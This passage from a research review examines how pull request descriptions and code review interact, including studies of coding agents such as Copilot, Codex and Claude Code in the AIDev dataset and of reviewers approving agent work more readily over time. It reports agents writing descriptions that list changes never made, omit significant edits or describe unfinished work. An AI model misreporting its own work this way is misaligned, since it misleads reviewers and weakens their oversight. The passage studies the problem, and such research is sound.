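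The GitHub data also end in June 2019, before AI tools that could write fluent descriptions were common. A detailed explanation then usually meant that a person had put in some effort and understood the change. Part of the association with merging may reflect that effort and understanding. If so, the same words would be a weaker sign of a good change when an AI system wrote them.

### Screenshots and recordings

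*An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (Hao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent data on screenshots, one of the elements that Pirouzkhah and colleagues left out. It compares 891 merged pull requests that had images or videos in their descriptions with 1,782 that had none, matched by project, type of change and size.

Pull requests with images or videos received 43% more comments and had 17% more reviewers than those without. They took 72% longer from first response to merge, although the total time to merge didn't differ significantly. After the review began, authors corrected something visible on the screen in 4.7% of these pull requests, compared with 1.2% of the others.

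This is the most encouraging result for descriptions, because corrections are a closer measure of defects caught than merges or comments are. A screenshot also gives the reviewer evidence of what the program does, beyond the author's written account. In the shop example, a screenshot of a 50-euro order with free delivery would show that the repair worked in that case.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Authors add screenshots mainly to changes that affect what users see, and such changes have more visible faults to correct. Matching by project, type and size doesn't remove this difference. The percentages also represent only about 42 pull requests in one group and 21 in the other. To isolate the effect of screenshots, researchers would have to show reviewers the same change with and without them.

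### How often the description is missing

Liu and colleagues found that more than 34% of over 333,000 pull requests had an empty description, according to both Pirouzkhah and colleagues and Hao and colleagues. In the survey, only 54% of developers said that most of the changes they received for review had a description, and they considered about half of those descriptions good.

The AI model's labels were too unreliable to show how many descriptions leave out the reason for a change. The 55% that stated a purpose may not have explained why the change was necessary. For example, "Make delivery free for orders of 50 euros" states a purpose but leaves out the reason, which might be that the shop's terms promise this and a customer complained. The reviewers Pascarella and colleagues studied asked about missing reasons often enough that rationale formed its own category.

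Some changes can be reviewed without a description. The title may be enough for a one-line repair, and a reviewer who helped plan the change already knows its purpose. Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that authors were more likely to write a description when the change included tests or complex code, or when the project was older, and less likely if they had already submitted many pull requests. The researchers suggest that experienced contributors and their reviewers share enough knowledge and trust to do without one. Skipping the description saves time, but it may leave reviewers with the least to check the code against when they already trust its author.

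Authors also wrote fewer descriptions for code with more "code smells" (signs of poor structure). So even if changes without descriptions had more defects, the missing descriptions might not be the cause.

A project's customs seem to matter more than any of these factors. The measured features of the change, its author and the project explained less than 3% of the variation in whether a description was present. Adding the remaining differences between projects raised this to about 25%. A team that wants better descriptions may get further by setting a shared expectation than by reminding individual authors. GitHub has let projects provide a description template since 2016, but a study that Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite found one in only about 1.2% of GitHub repositories.

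### How long reviewers look at it

Eye-tracking studies record where reviewers look, but there is little evidence on descriptions. In *Beyond the Code Itself*, Ford, Behroozi and colleagues asked 42 students on an advanced computing course to judge a pull request for a tic-tac-toe game, together with the author's GitHub profile. They analysed the eye movements of 20 of the students.

On average, these participants spent 57% of their looking time on code. They spent another 32% on what the researchers called technical signals, including the pull request's title and the author's past work, and 10% on social signals such as the author's picture and name. Five of the 20 looked at the technical signals longer than at the code. Based on the published percentages, the title alone received about 5% of looking time on average, ranging from less than 1% to 18%.

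The areas that Ford and colleagues measured did not include a full description, so their results can't show how long reviewers spend reading one. Their small mock-up, with its prominent profile page, may also have drawn more attention to the author than developers would give at work. In an eye-tracking thesis by Rasgorshek (2024), people looked most at a pull request's title, comments and number of added lines. GitHub displays the description as the first comment, so some of the time they spent on comments may have been spent reading descriptions.

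The description could have a large influence on the review even if reviewers only glance at it. Three sentences take about 15 seconds to read, and the experts in *Code Review Comprehension* used what they read at the start to judge the code that followed. Asking reviewers whether the description affected them may not show whether it did. Ford and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 20 participants, all of whom had looked at the author's picture, but when the researchers asked all 42 participants what they had considered in their decision, only one mentioned the picture.

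## Can the way a change is presented make reviewers miss defects?

The way a change is presented can probably make reviewers miss defects, but nobody seems to have tested this with author-written descriptions. The closest experiments varied a hint about the code's difficulty, a comment from an earlier reviewer, a machine-written review, or the author's apparent rank. In one, a single comment raised the share of reviewers who found a certain defect from 12% to 62%, so text shown beside the code can change what reviewers detect. But that comment was true and useful, and the evidence that false or reassuring text does harm is much weaker.

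### An experiment that would settle the question

Suppose the online shop changes its delivery rules again. The author adds the new rule in `checkout/delivery` and renames a function in five other files. In one of those five, `basket/total`, the author also edits a comparison and gets it wrong. Researchers could give the same diff to three randomly chosen groups of reviewers and vary only the description:

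| Group | Description |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Adds the new delivery rule in `checkout/delivery`, edits the comparison in `basket/total`, and renames a function in five files. |
| Missing | None |
| Misleading | Adds the new delivery rule in `checkout/delivery`. Everything else is renaming. |

The accurate description mentions the faulty edit without revealing the fault. Everyone would also receive the shop's terms, because reviewers without a description could not otherwise tell that the comparison is wrong.

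Without the group that gets no description, the experiment could not show whether the accurate description helped reviewers, the misleading one hurt them, or both. For example, if 60% of reviewers found the defect with the accurate description, 50% with no description, and 35% with the misleading one, that would show both effects. A second planted defect, in `checkout/delivery`, would show whether the misleading description makes reviewers find fewer defects overall or only different ones.

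Researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group, each reviewing one such change, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%. Most experiments on code review have had fewer reviewers, but a study of this size is feasible. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each.

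Conley proposed a similar test after the Cisco study, but it had no group with misleading notes. Neither test would count the mistakes that authors correct while writing.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the author's description of a change and measures which defects reviewers find. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier controlled experiments on code review, none of which varied the description. The list omits the experiment by Baum and colleagues, but that one didn't vary the description either. In the closest of the nine, some of the 14 participants were told which part of a change had made the other edits necessary, as a good description might explain. That experiment measured how well they understood the change, not which defects they found. In 2026, Pirouzkhah and colleagues still wrote that nobody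 had systematically investigated the role of descriptions.

In at least one recorded case, a person accepted faulty code after reading a false description of it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, a 2023 experiment, a participant chose an incorrect AI suggestion and gave "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason. According to the opening comment, the code settled ties alphabetically, but it did not. The participant had also tested the suggestion on only one input, and might have accepted it without the comment. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that the way a change is framed can also sway automated reviewers.

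### Three possible mechanisms

A description could affect a reviewer in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

| Mechanism | Example in a description | Effect on ratings, comments or gaze | Effect on defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a verdict | "A simple, low-risk fix" | Shifts ratings of how hard code is to understand | Untested |
| Attention drawn to named places or problems | "Start with `checkout/delivery`" | Reviewers comment on the same places as each other | Helped with one rarely considered kind of defect; harm to others neither shown nor ruled out |
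| Trust in the source | "Written by our principal engineer" | Shifts ratings and gaze, and in one study approvals | None found so far |

### A verdict given in advance

Anchoring means people's judgments stay too close to a starting value. In the classic demonstration, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of what share of United Nations members are African countries. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) tested whether anchoring also affects people's judgments of how understandable code is.

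Their 256 participants, 206 of them students, each read one short piece of Java code and rated how hard it was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Beforehand, one group read that an expert system had rated the code 3, another read that it had rated the code 8, and a third received no rating. The expert system didn't exist. Combining the paper's averages for students and professionals gives these ratings:

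| Average difficulty rating | Told "3" | No rating given | Told "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier code | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Harder code | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

The hint had a statistically significant effect overall, and the researchers found no sign that professionals resisted it better than students. On the harder code, ratings moved in the direction of the hint. The results were less consistent on the easier code, where people who had read "8" gave a lower average rating than people who had read nothing. The code's actual difficulty influenced ratings more than twice as strongly as the hint did.

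This experiment can't show whether a verdict makes people miss defects, because the researchers told all participants that the code was free of bugs and didn't test whether they had understood it. An earlier experiment that Wyrich and colleagues cite did test understanding. In that experiment, 43 students saw a made-up difficulty score beside the code. The score strongly shifted their ratings but didn't affect how well they understood the code.

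A verdict may therefore change what reviewers say about code without changing how well they read it. It could still do harm if reviewers who expect a simple change stop looking sooner, but neither experiment tested that. There is better evidence that ratings of how easy a change is to review, like those Ram and colleagues collected, may partly reflect what the author told the reviewer to expect.

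### A comment that names a defect

*Primers or Reminders* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) measured whether reviewers found defects after seeing a comment about a similar one. The researchers asked 85 people, about two thirds of them working programmers, to each review one of two small Java changes. Each change had three planted functional defects, two of one kind and one of another. Half of the participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar defects. The researchers then counted how many participants found the other defect of that kind and how many found the defect of the different kind.

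The comment on the first change was about a missing null check, so the program crashes if a caller passes it an empty value. Reviewers seldom look for this defect because they assume the caller has already checked the value. The comment on the second change was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returns the wrong answer.

| Remaining defect | Saw the comment | Saw no comment | Difference | p-value |
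|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1: null check, same kind as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | +50 points | below 0.001 |
| Change 1: corner case, different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | −16 points | 0.28 |
| Change 2: corner case, same kind as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | +13 points | 0.34 |
| Change 2: null check, different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | −5 points | 0.73 |

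Reviewers who saw the comment about the null check were about five times as likely to find the second missing check. The paper's figure of 12 times is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The comment about the corner case had no clear effect, perhaps because reviewers look for such errors anyway. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of problems they would otherwise overlook, and don't distract them from other defects.

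The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this one kind of defect, but the data are not enough to establish the second half. In both changes, people who saw a comment found the other kind of defect somewhat less often. These differences could easily be chance, but they could also be real. The rough 95% confidence intervals run from 43 percentage points worse to 11 points better for the first change, and from 33 points worse to 23 points better for the second.

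The experiment didn't find that comments distract reviewers, but it was too small to rule this out. The researchers argue that a larger sample would have revealed at most a trivial effect. However, a loss of 16 points would not be trivial, since it is about as large as the gap Fregnan and colleagues found between the first file and the last. Some participants who missed the null check in the second change also said they had concentrated too much on logic errors.

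General instructions can have a similar effect. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which some of the 150 participants were explicitly asked to focus on security. This request alone reportedly made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain. If the figure is again an odds ratio, the probability of detection rose by a smaller factor.

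An author could use this effect to help the reviewer. For example, ending a description with "please check what happens when the basket is empty" could draw reviewers' attention to a problem they might not otherwise consider. However, authors can only do this for problems they suspect. The warnings in both experiments were also about real problems, so neither experiment shows what happens when a description says that everything is fine or points reviewers to the wrong place.

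### A machine-written review

Tufano and colleagues gave reviewers a much longer text to start from. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, completed 72 reviews of programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 faults across 12 versions of these programs. Most concerned maintainability, and about a quarter to a third were functional defects.

In a third of the reviews, participants started with no comments. In another third, they started with a review by ChatGPT using GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In the rest, they started with a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had written and then had ChatGPT rephrase to look AI-generated. Participants could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

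| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines that received comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

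ChatGPT, using GPT-4, identified 42% of the planted faults on average, a figure now of historical interest. Reviewers who started from its reviews kept 89% of the problems it reported. Their final reviews listed more problems than reviews written from scratch, but most of the additional problems were minor, and they contained no larger a share of the planted faults.

People without help found about half of the planted faults. If people with ChatGPT's review had also found half of the 58% that it missed, they would have found about 71% in total. They found only 50%, so they seem to have added very little to the review. The faults that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, which would explain part of the shortfall.

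The estimate is also imprecise. After adjusting for the program, the type of fault and the reviewer's experience, the researchers found practically the same odds of reporting a planted fault with and without ChatGPT's review. But with only 24 reviews in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds, so ChatGPT's review could have made reviewers noticeably better or worse at finding these faults.

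Reviewers who received ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the places it had pointed out. They each commented on about as many lines as reviewers without help, but they chose the same lines as one another more often. For one program, the researchers compared three reviewers from each group. The three without help reported eight problems in places where only one of them commented, and the three with ChatGPT's review reported three such problems. If this is typical, adding a second reviewer helps less when both have read the same text first. The study recorded only where people commented, so some may have read the rest of the code and found nothing to say about it.

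Reviewers' confidence and the time they took didn't depend significantly on whether they had received a review, although reviews with help took longer on average. If ChatGPT's review did narrow reviewers' search, they apparently didn't notice. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after people have submitted their own comments.

This experiment is the best evidence that a long text beside the code can limit what reviewers search for, but it tested lists of problems, not descriptions. Reviewers may trust an author's description more or less than they trust a tool's review. The experiment also didn't include a review with deliberately false claims. When the list was complete, reviewers who relied on it did very well.

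### Who the author seems to be

Three experiments kept the code the same and changed the apparent author. None of them reports how many planted defects reviewers found.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 60 real pull requests to 37 students in a brain scanner. For each one, the students saw a picture of the supposed author (a woman, a man or a computer) for five seconds, then had 25 seconds to accept or reject a change of fewer than ten lines. Different students saw the same change attributed to different authors. The students accepted 84.4% of the changes labelled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 78.0% of those labelled as a machine's.

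The researchers conclude that people are less likely to accept a machine's work. But acceptance rates for the machine and the man differ by less than two percentage points, and most of the difference between machine and human work comes from the higher acceptance of women's changes. The "machine" was also an automated repair tool that predates modern AI systems. Most importantly, an acceptance rate, like a merge rate, doesn't show whether people made more mistakes, and the researchers didn't analyse sound and faulty changes separately.

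*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring mistakes. The researchers seem to have presented the same experiment in 2024 as *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review*. They tracked the eye movements of 37 students who judged six bug fixes for a large Java charting program, with ten minutes for each. The bug report labeled the fix high or low priority and attributed it to a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a less experienced one paid $40.

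| | High priority | Low priority | Senior author | Junior author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| Fixes accepted | 56% | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Average time | 449 seconds | 406 seconds | 429 seconds | 420 seconds |

Participants spent longer on fixes labelled high priority and rated their overall quality higher, although the label was unrelated to the code. The author's rank affected which parts of the program participants looked at, but not their ratings. Neither label had a significant effect on accuracy or acceptance, but with 222 reviews, the study could have missed a ten-point difference in accuracy. Because the researchers tested many outcomes, one or both of the weak results for time (p = 0.04) and quality (p = 0.03) could be due to chance.

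The much larger experiment at Microsoft did find that rank affected ratings. Butler and colleagues attributed each piece of code to either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a principal engineer. Reviewers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to the principal engineer. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in ratings of the code and 0.18 in ratings of the author's competence. The researchers suggest that working in a hierarchy makes professionals respond to rank more than the students in Yabesi and colleagues' study did. Sample size is another explanation, since the student experiment had 222 reviews and would usually miss an effect this small.

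The author's rank didn't change the number of comments that the Microsoft engineers left. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted defects, eight in total, but the paper doesn't report how many the reviewers found. Checking the existing comments against those defects could provide the first large test of whether an author's rank affects detection. Butler and colleagues also varied a sentence in the description that stated whether the author had used AI. It had no detectable effect on any rating by these engineers, 98% of whom used AI to write code themselves.

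In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of either a person or an AI system. Some revisions were incorrect, so accepting one of these meant missing a defect. The label had no statistically supported effect, but code complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

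Knowing that code came from AI may even make people more careful. The same paper describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired AI-generated code. Telling them its source led them to check more in some ways and improved some of their results.

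## What happens to review when an AI agent writes both the change and its description?

People who repeatedly review agent-written changes on GitHub approve more of them and comment less as they gain experience. Nobody knows whether they also miss more defects, because researchers counted only approvals and comments. Agents' descriptions rarely conflict with the code in obvious ways, but the only large check would overlook most subtle errors.

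Nearly all of this evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 GitHub projects, largely from the first seven months of 2025. Because the studies share data, they can't confirm one another the way independent studies could. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the figures on their mistakes are out of date, though reviewers' habits may have changed less.

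### Descriptions that don't match the code

When an agent writes the description, the reviewer starts from the agent's account of its own work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, estimated how often that account is wrong. They gave each of 23,247 changes a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file match + 0.3 × task match

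The length match compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file match checks whether the agent modified the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests. The task match checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers flagged the 406 changes (1.7%) that scored below 0.61.

This method can't detect a false statement about what the code does. Suppose an agent repairs the online shop and writes that orders of exactly 50 euros now ship free, but the condition still reads "greater than 50". The length, the files and the wording all fit, so the change scores close to 1. The weights also let a change pass when it fails completely on length or task. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a change with a 0 on either of those and a 1 on the other parts scores 0.7 and passes. A 0 on files alone gives 0.6, which is just low enough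 for a flag.

Two of the researchers also labelled 600 changes by hand. The score had flagged only 55% of the changes they considered clearly mismatched, and 26% of its flags were false alarms. Correcting for both errors would raise the estimate from 1.7% to about 2.4%. The true figure could be higher because the researchers counted partial mismatches as matches. They also chose the 600 changes to cover the whole range of scores, which probably left the mismatches that the score missed underrepresented.

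The researchers classified 432 changes with a partial or clear mismatch by type of fault. In 45% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained only placeholder or generic text. Many of these cases came from the flagged group, so the percentages partly reflect which faults the score detects best. Omissions may be more dangerous for a reviewer, because it is easier to notice that a listed test is missing than to notice an edit the description leaves out.

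### Why projects merged so few of the flagged changes

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged changes and 80.0% of the rest. Most of that gap comes from a single agent.

| Agent | Changes flagged | Flagged changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
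| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Gong and colleagues think that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust. Reviewers may well have rejected a change because they noticed a false claim in its description. But an agent that loses track of what it has done probably also writes worse code, and reviewers may have rejected the change because of the code. The researchers adjusted for change size, task type and agent, but had no measure of code quality.

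Many of the Copilot changes may have been unfinished. The paper advises reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that the agent sometimes described work it never did, which would leave nothing to merge. Excluding Copilot's changes, projects merged 62% of the flagged changes and about 82% of the others, so the gap falls from 52 percentage points to 20.

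Flagged changes also received fewer comments, 0.37 on average compared with 0.64. If reviewers regularly caught false claims, we might expect comments pointing them out, although a maintainer can also close a change without commenting. Projects still merged 115 of the flagged changes, and the records don't show whether anyone had noticed the mismatch.

### Five agents, five styles

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents' descriptions with people's responses. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code excerpts, Claude Code wrote long ones with emojis, and Cursor wrote polite, plain text. Devin stood out most for following title conventions and splitting its work into many commits.

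Codex's changes had the highest merge rate (83%) and the quickest decisions. Copilot's received the most comments and had the lowest merge rate (43%). Cursor's received the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate (65%), so a reviewer's tone is a weak predictor of whether a change is merged.

The researchers report that changes with better-structured descriptions got faster responses, but acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain this. Other explanations are hard to rule out with five agents, because anything that only Codex does will correlate with quick merging. Pirouzkhah and colleagues had found that fuller descriptions of human-written changes went with slower reviews.

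Headings also probably had little effect on the Codex decisions because those decisions were so fast. Half of Codex's changes were merged or closed within 0.02 hours, about a minute, and few people can read a description and check a diff that fast. The person who asked Codex for the work may have inspected it before submitting it, or may have merged it without reading it closely.

### Longer descriptions, but not always larger changes

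Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 changes that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 and matched them with 567 changes that the same developers had submitted without an agent.

| | With Claude Code | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added, median | 48 | 24 |
| Files changed, median | 2 | 2 |
| Words in the description, median | 355 | 56 |
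| Changes with more than one purpose | 40% | 12% |
| Merged | 84% | 91% |

Reviewers of the Claude Code changes therefore got about six times as much description and twice as much new code. The typical change was still far below SmartBear's limit of 200 lines. The number of purposes a change has may matter more than its size, since McLoughlin recommends that teams limit each submission to one logical change. But when a change had a second purpose, it was often to add tests for the new code, which most reviewers would welcome.

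Claude Code isn't typical of all agents in the size of its changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written changes with as many human-written ones from popular Python projects. Claude Code and Devin made larger changes than people did, and Copilot made smaller ones. Overall, the number of changed lines did not differ significantly between agents and people, so size in general can't explain any difficulty in reviewing agents' work in these projects.

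### How many changes does a person review?

Most agent-written changes in AIDev have no recorded review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a paper from May 2026, put the share at 61.4%. Where there was a review, it often came only from another AI system. The picture changes when agents and people are compared within the same projects:

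| Who reviewed the change | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI systems | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI systems | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| At least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of changes, whether a person or an agent had written them. Agent-written changes were slightly more likely to get at least some review. The high overall share of agent-written changes without review comes from the remaining projects, where it was 74%. A project's customs seem to affect review more than whether the author is an AI agent.

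About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. If we exclude these instructions, as well as commands to automated tools, reviewed changes written by agents received about 0.6 human comments each, compared with 1.1 for those written by people. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks", so not all of them are criticisms.

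The 61.4% figure is probably too high. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments on agent-written changes. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* reports exactly that number of general discussion comments for the dataset, and lists 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 comments on particular lines separately. If Duma and colleagues used only the discussion comments, they counted a change as unreviewed when someone approved it without joining the discussion. Based on all three kinds of record, 22% of the changes received a written comment from a person, rather than 16%.

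A missing review may also mean something different for an agent's work. If a developer asks an agent for a change, reads it and merges it, the developer has checked code they didn't write, but GitHub may show no review. When a developer merges their own unreviewed code, only the author has seen it.

### Approval rises with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of habituation, where reviewers become less careful after seeing many agent-written changes. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews, so a change in who was reviewing can't explain the results.

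| | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, average per reviewer (first and second half) | 30.5% | 36.6% |
| Approved, all reviews (first and last tenth) | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested (first and last tenth) | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review (first and last tenth) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review (first and last tenth) | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from submission to review (first and second half) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

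Where the approval rate was 30%, reviewers only commented in most of the remaining reviews, rather than rejecting the change. Only 52% of reviewers followed the trend and became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

The same researchers checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of human-written changes in the same projects. The rate for agents' changes had risen to 42% by July, while the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29% by June. The size of agents' changes stayed about the same. Something specific to agents therefore seems to have changed, either their work or how people treated it.

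*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found the same rise in approval, but it is not independent confirmation because it shares two authors with the first paper and uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews. It adds an analysis of the comments.

### Fading scrutiny, or better agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* favours fading scrutiny over learned trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that people who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

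However, reviewers usually comment less when they approve a change. If approving reviews contained no comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, a rise in the approval rate from 27.9% to 42.4% would by itself lower the overall average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, which is nearly the whole observed drop. Some approvals do include comments, so the real effect must be smaller, but fewer comments and more approvals are still not two independent signs that reviewers are less careful.

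The comments that reviewers did write changed little. Their average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, so words per review fell because reviewers wrote fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found no significant decline in references to specific code, suggestions for action or variety of vocabulary. This counts somewhat against fading scrutiny, since a bored reviewer might write vaguer comments. Scrutiny could still have faded, because someone who reads only half of a change can comment sensibly on that half.

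The longer wait before a review is also weak evidence that reviewers were careless. They may have had a growing backlog or put off agents' routine changes.

The rival explanation is that agents improved, or that people learned which of their changes to trust. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and neither habituation paper includes a measure of code quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues provide a rough one, using the SZZ algorithm to link bug fixes to earlier changes. At every stage of the projects' use of agents, merged agent changes were linked to later bugs no more often than human-written ones, and usually slightly less often. The share of agent changes linked to bugs also fell over the period of use, most clearly between its second and third quarters.

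If agents were introducing fewer bugs, approving more of their work was reasonable. But people had less time to find bugs in later changes before data collection ended in November 2025, so part of the fall may be artificial. SZZ also makes errors, as the Mozilla study illustrated. The analysis covered only merged changes, so it tested agents and reviewers together.

To separate the two explanations, *Habituation at the Gate* tested whether a reviewer's experience or the calendar date better predicted approval. Experience did, which the researchers take as evidence against a general improvement in agents. But for any one reviewer, experience and the date increase together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experience could also improve reviewers' judgment as easily as it could bore them. A developer who has seen 50 agent-written documentation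 updates may be right to check the next one quickly and spend the time saved on a change to the payment system.

Agents may have improved while reviewers became less careful. Suppose agents' early changes contain a serious defect 20% of the time and reviewers catch half of them, so 10% of changes still have one after review. If agents improve until only 10% of their changes have a defect, but reviewers now catch just a fifth of them, 8% still have one after review. Slightly fewer defects get through even though reviewers have become much worse at catching them, so approval rates and later bugs can't reveal the decline.

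### Reading code labelled as AI-written

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as written by an invented AI tool. Some participants saw a given part with the label, and others saw it without.

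Participants looked longer at the labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line section and about five seconds for a six-line section. For the shortest sections, the difference was negligible. Participants' eyes jumped about as far between resting points with the label as without it. Longer jumps suggest skimming, so the researchers conclude that people read labelled code as thoroughly as unlabelled code.

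This is evidence against the idea that people automatically relax when they see that AI wrote the code. However, the label was highlighted and included the prompt supposedly given to the AI tool, and either the highlighting or the prompt could have drawn extra attention. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them. The sessions lasted an hour, so they can't show what happens after months of reviewing agents' work.

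In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt, seven of them as documentation, five as a requirement to check the code against, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code.

When an agent writes both the code and the description, the prompt may be the only account of the change that the agent did not write. If the prompt states the requirement correctly, a reviewer could therefore use it to catch a wrong intention behind both the code and the description, such as applying the shop's 50-euro limit before discounts.

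### What reviewers say they demand

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes, and 65% said they initially trust them less.

| Respondents' usual practice | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
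| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If one part remains uncertain, block the change until that is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If one part remains uncertain, approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them. On average, they ranked understanding the author's intention from the description first for human-written changes but fourth for AI-written ones, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking tests and inspecting the surrounding code. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." If reviewers actually work this way, a misleading description from an agent should do less harm than one from a trusted colleague.

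Reviewers may not behave this way. The questionnaire put the two kinds of change side by side, which encourages people to describe a contrast, and reviewers' beliefs about their own habits have proved unreliable before. In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, disclosing AI use changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments. But the disclosure was easy to miss. Only 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback on code with the disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 without it. The disclosure also described a person using AI as a tool, while the questionnaire asked about changes written mainly by an AI system.

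The survey and the GitHub records may be consistent, because people can start out sceptical of agents and relax later. Reviewers on GitHub at first approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones. In the survey, people who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust between the two, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and only borderline significant. More than a third of all respondents trusted AI-written changes at least as much as human-written ones from the start.

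## How do people review AI-written plans before approving them?

People often read AI-written plans quickly, and in an experiment with 248 participants, they trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. Researchers have tried making plans easier to comment on, letting people edit them, and asking questions about them. These measures changed what people did, but none has clearly made them better at catching flaws.

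### What developers say they do

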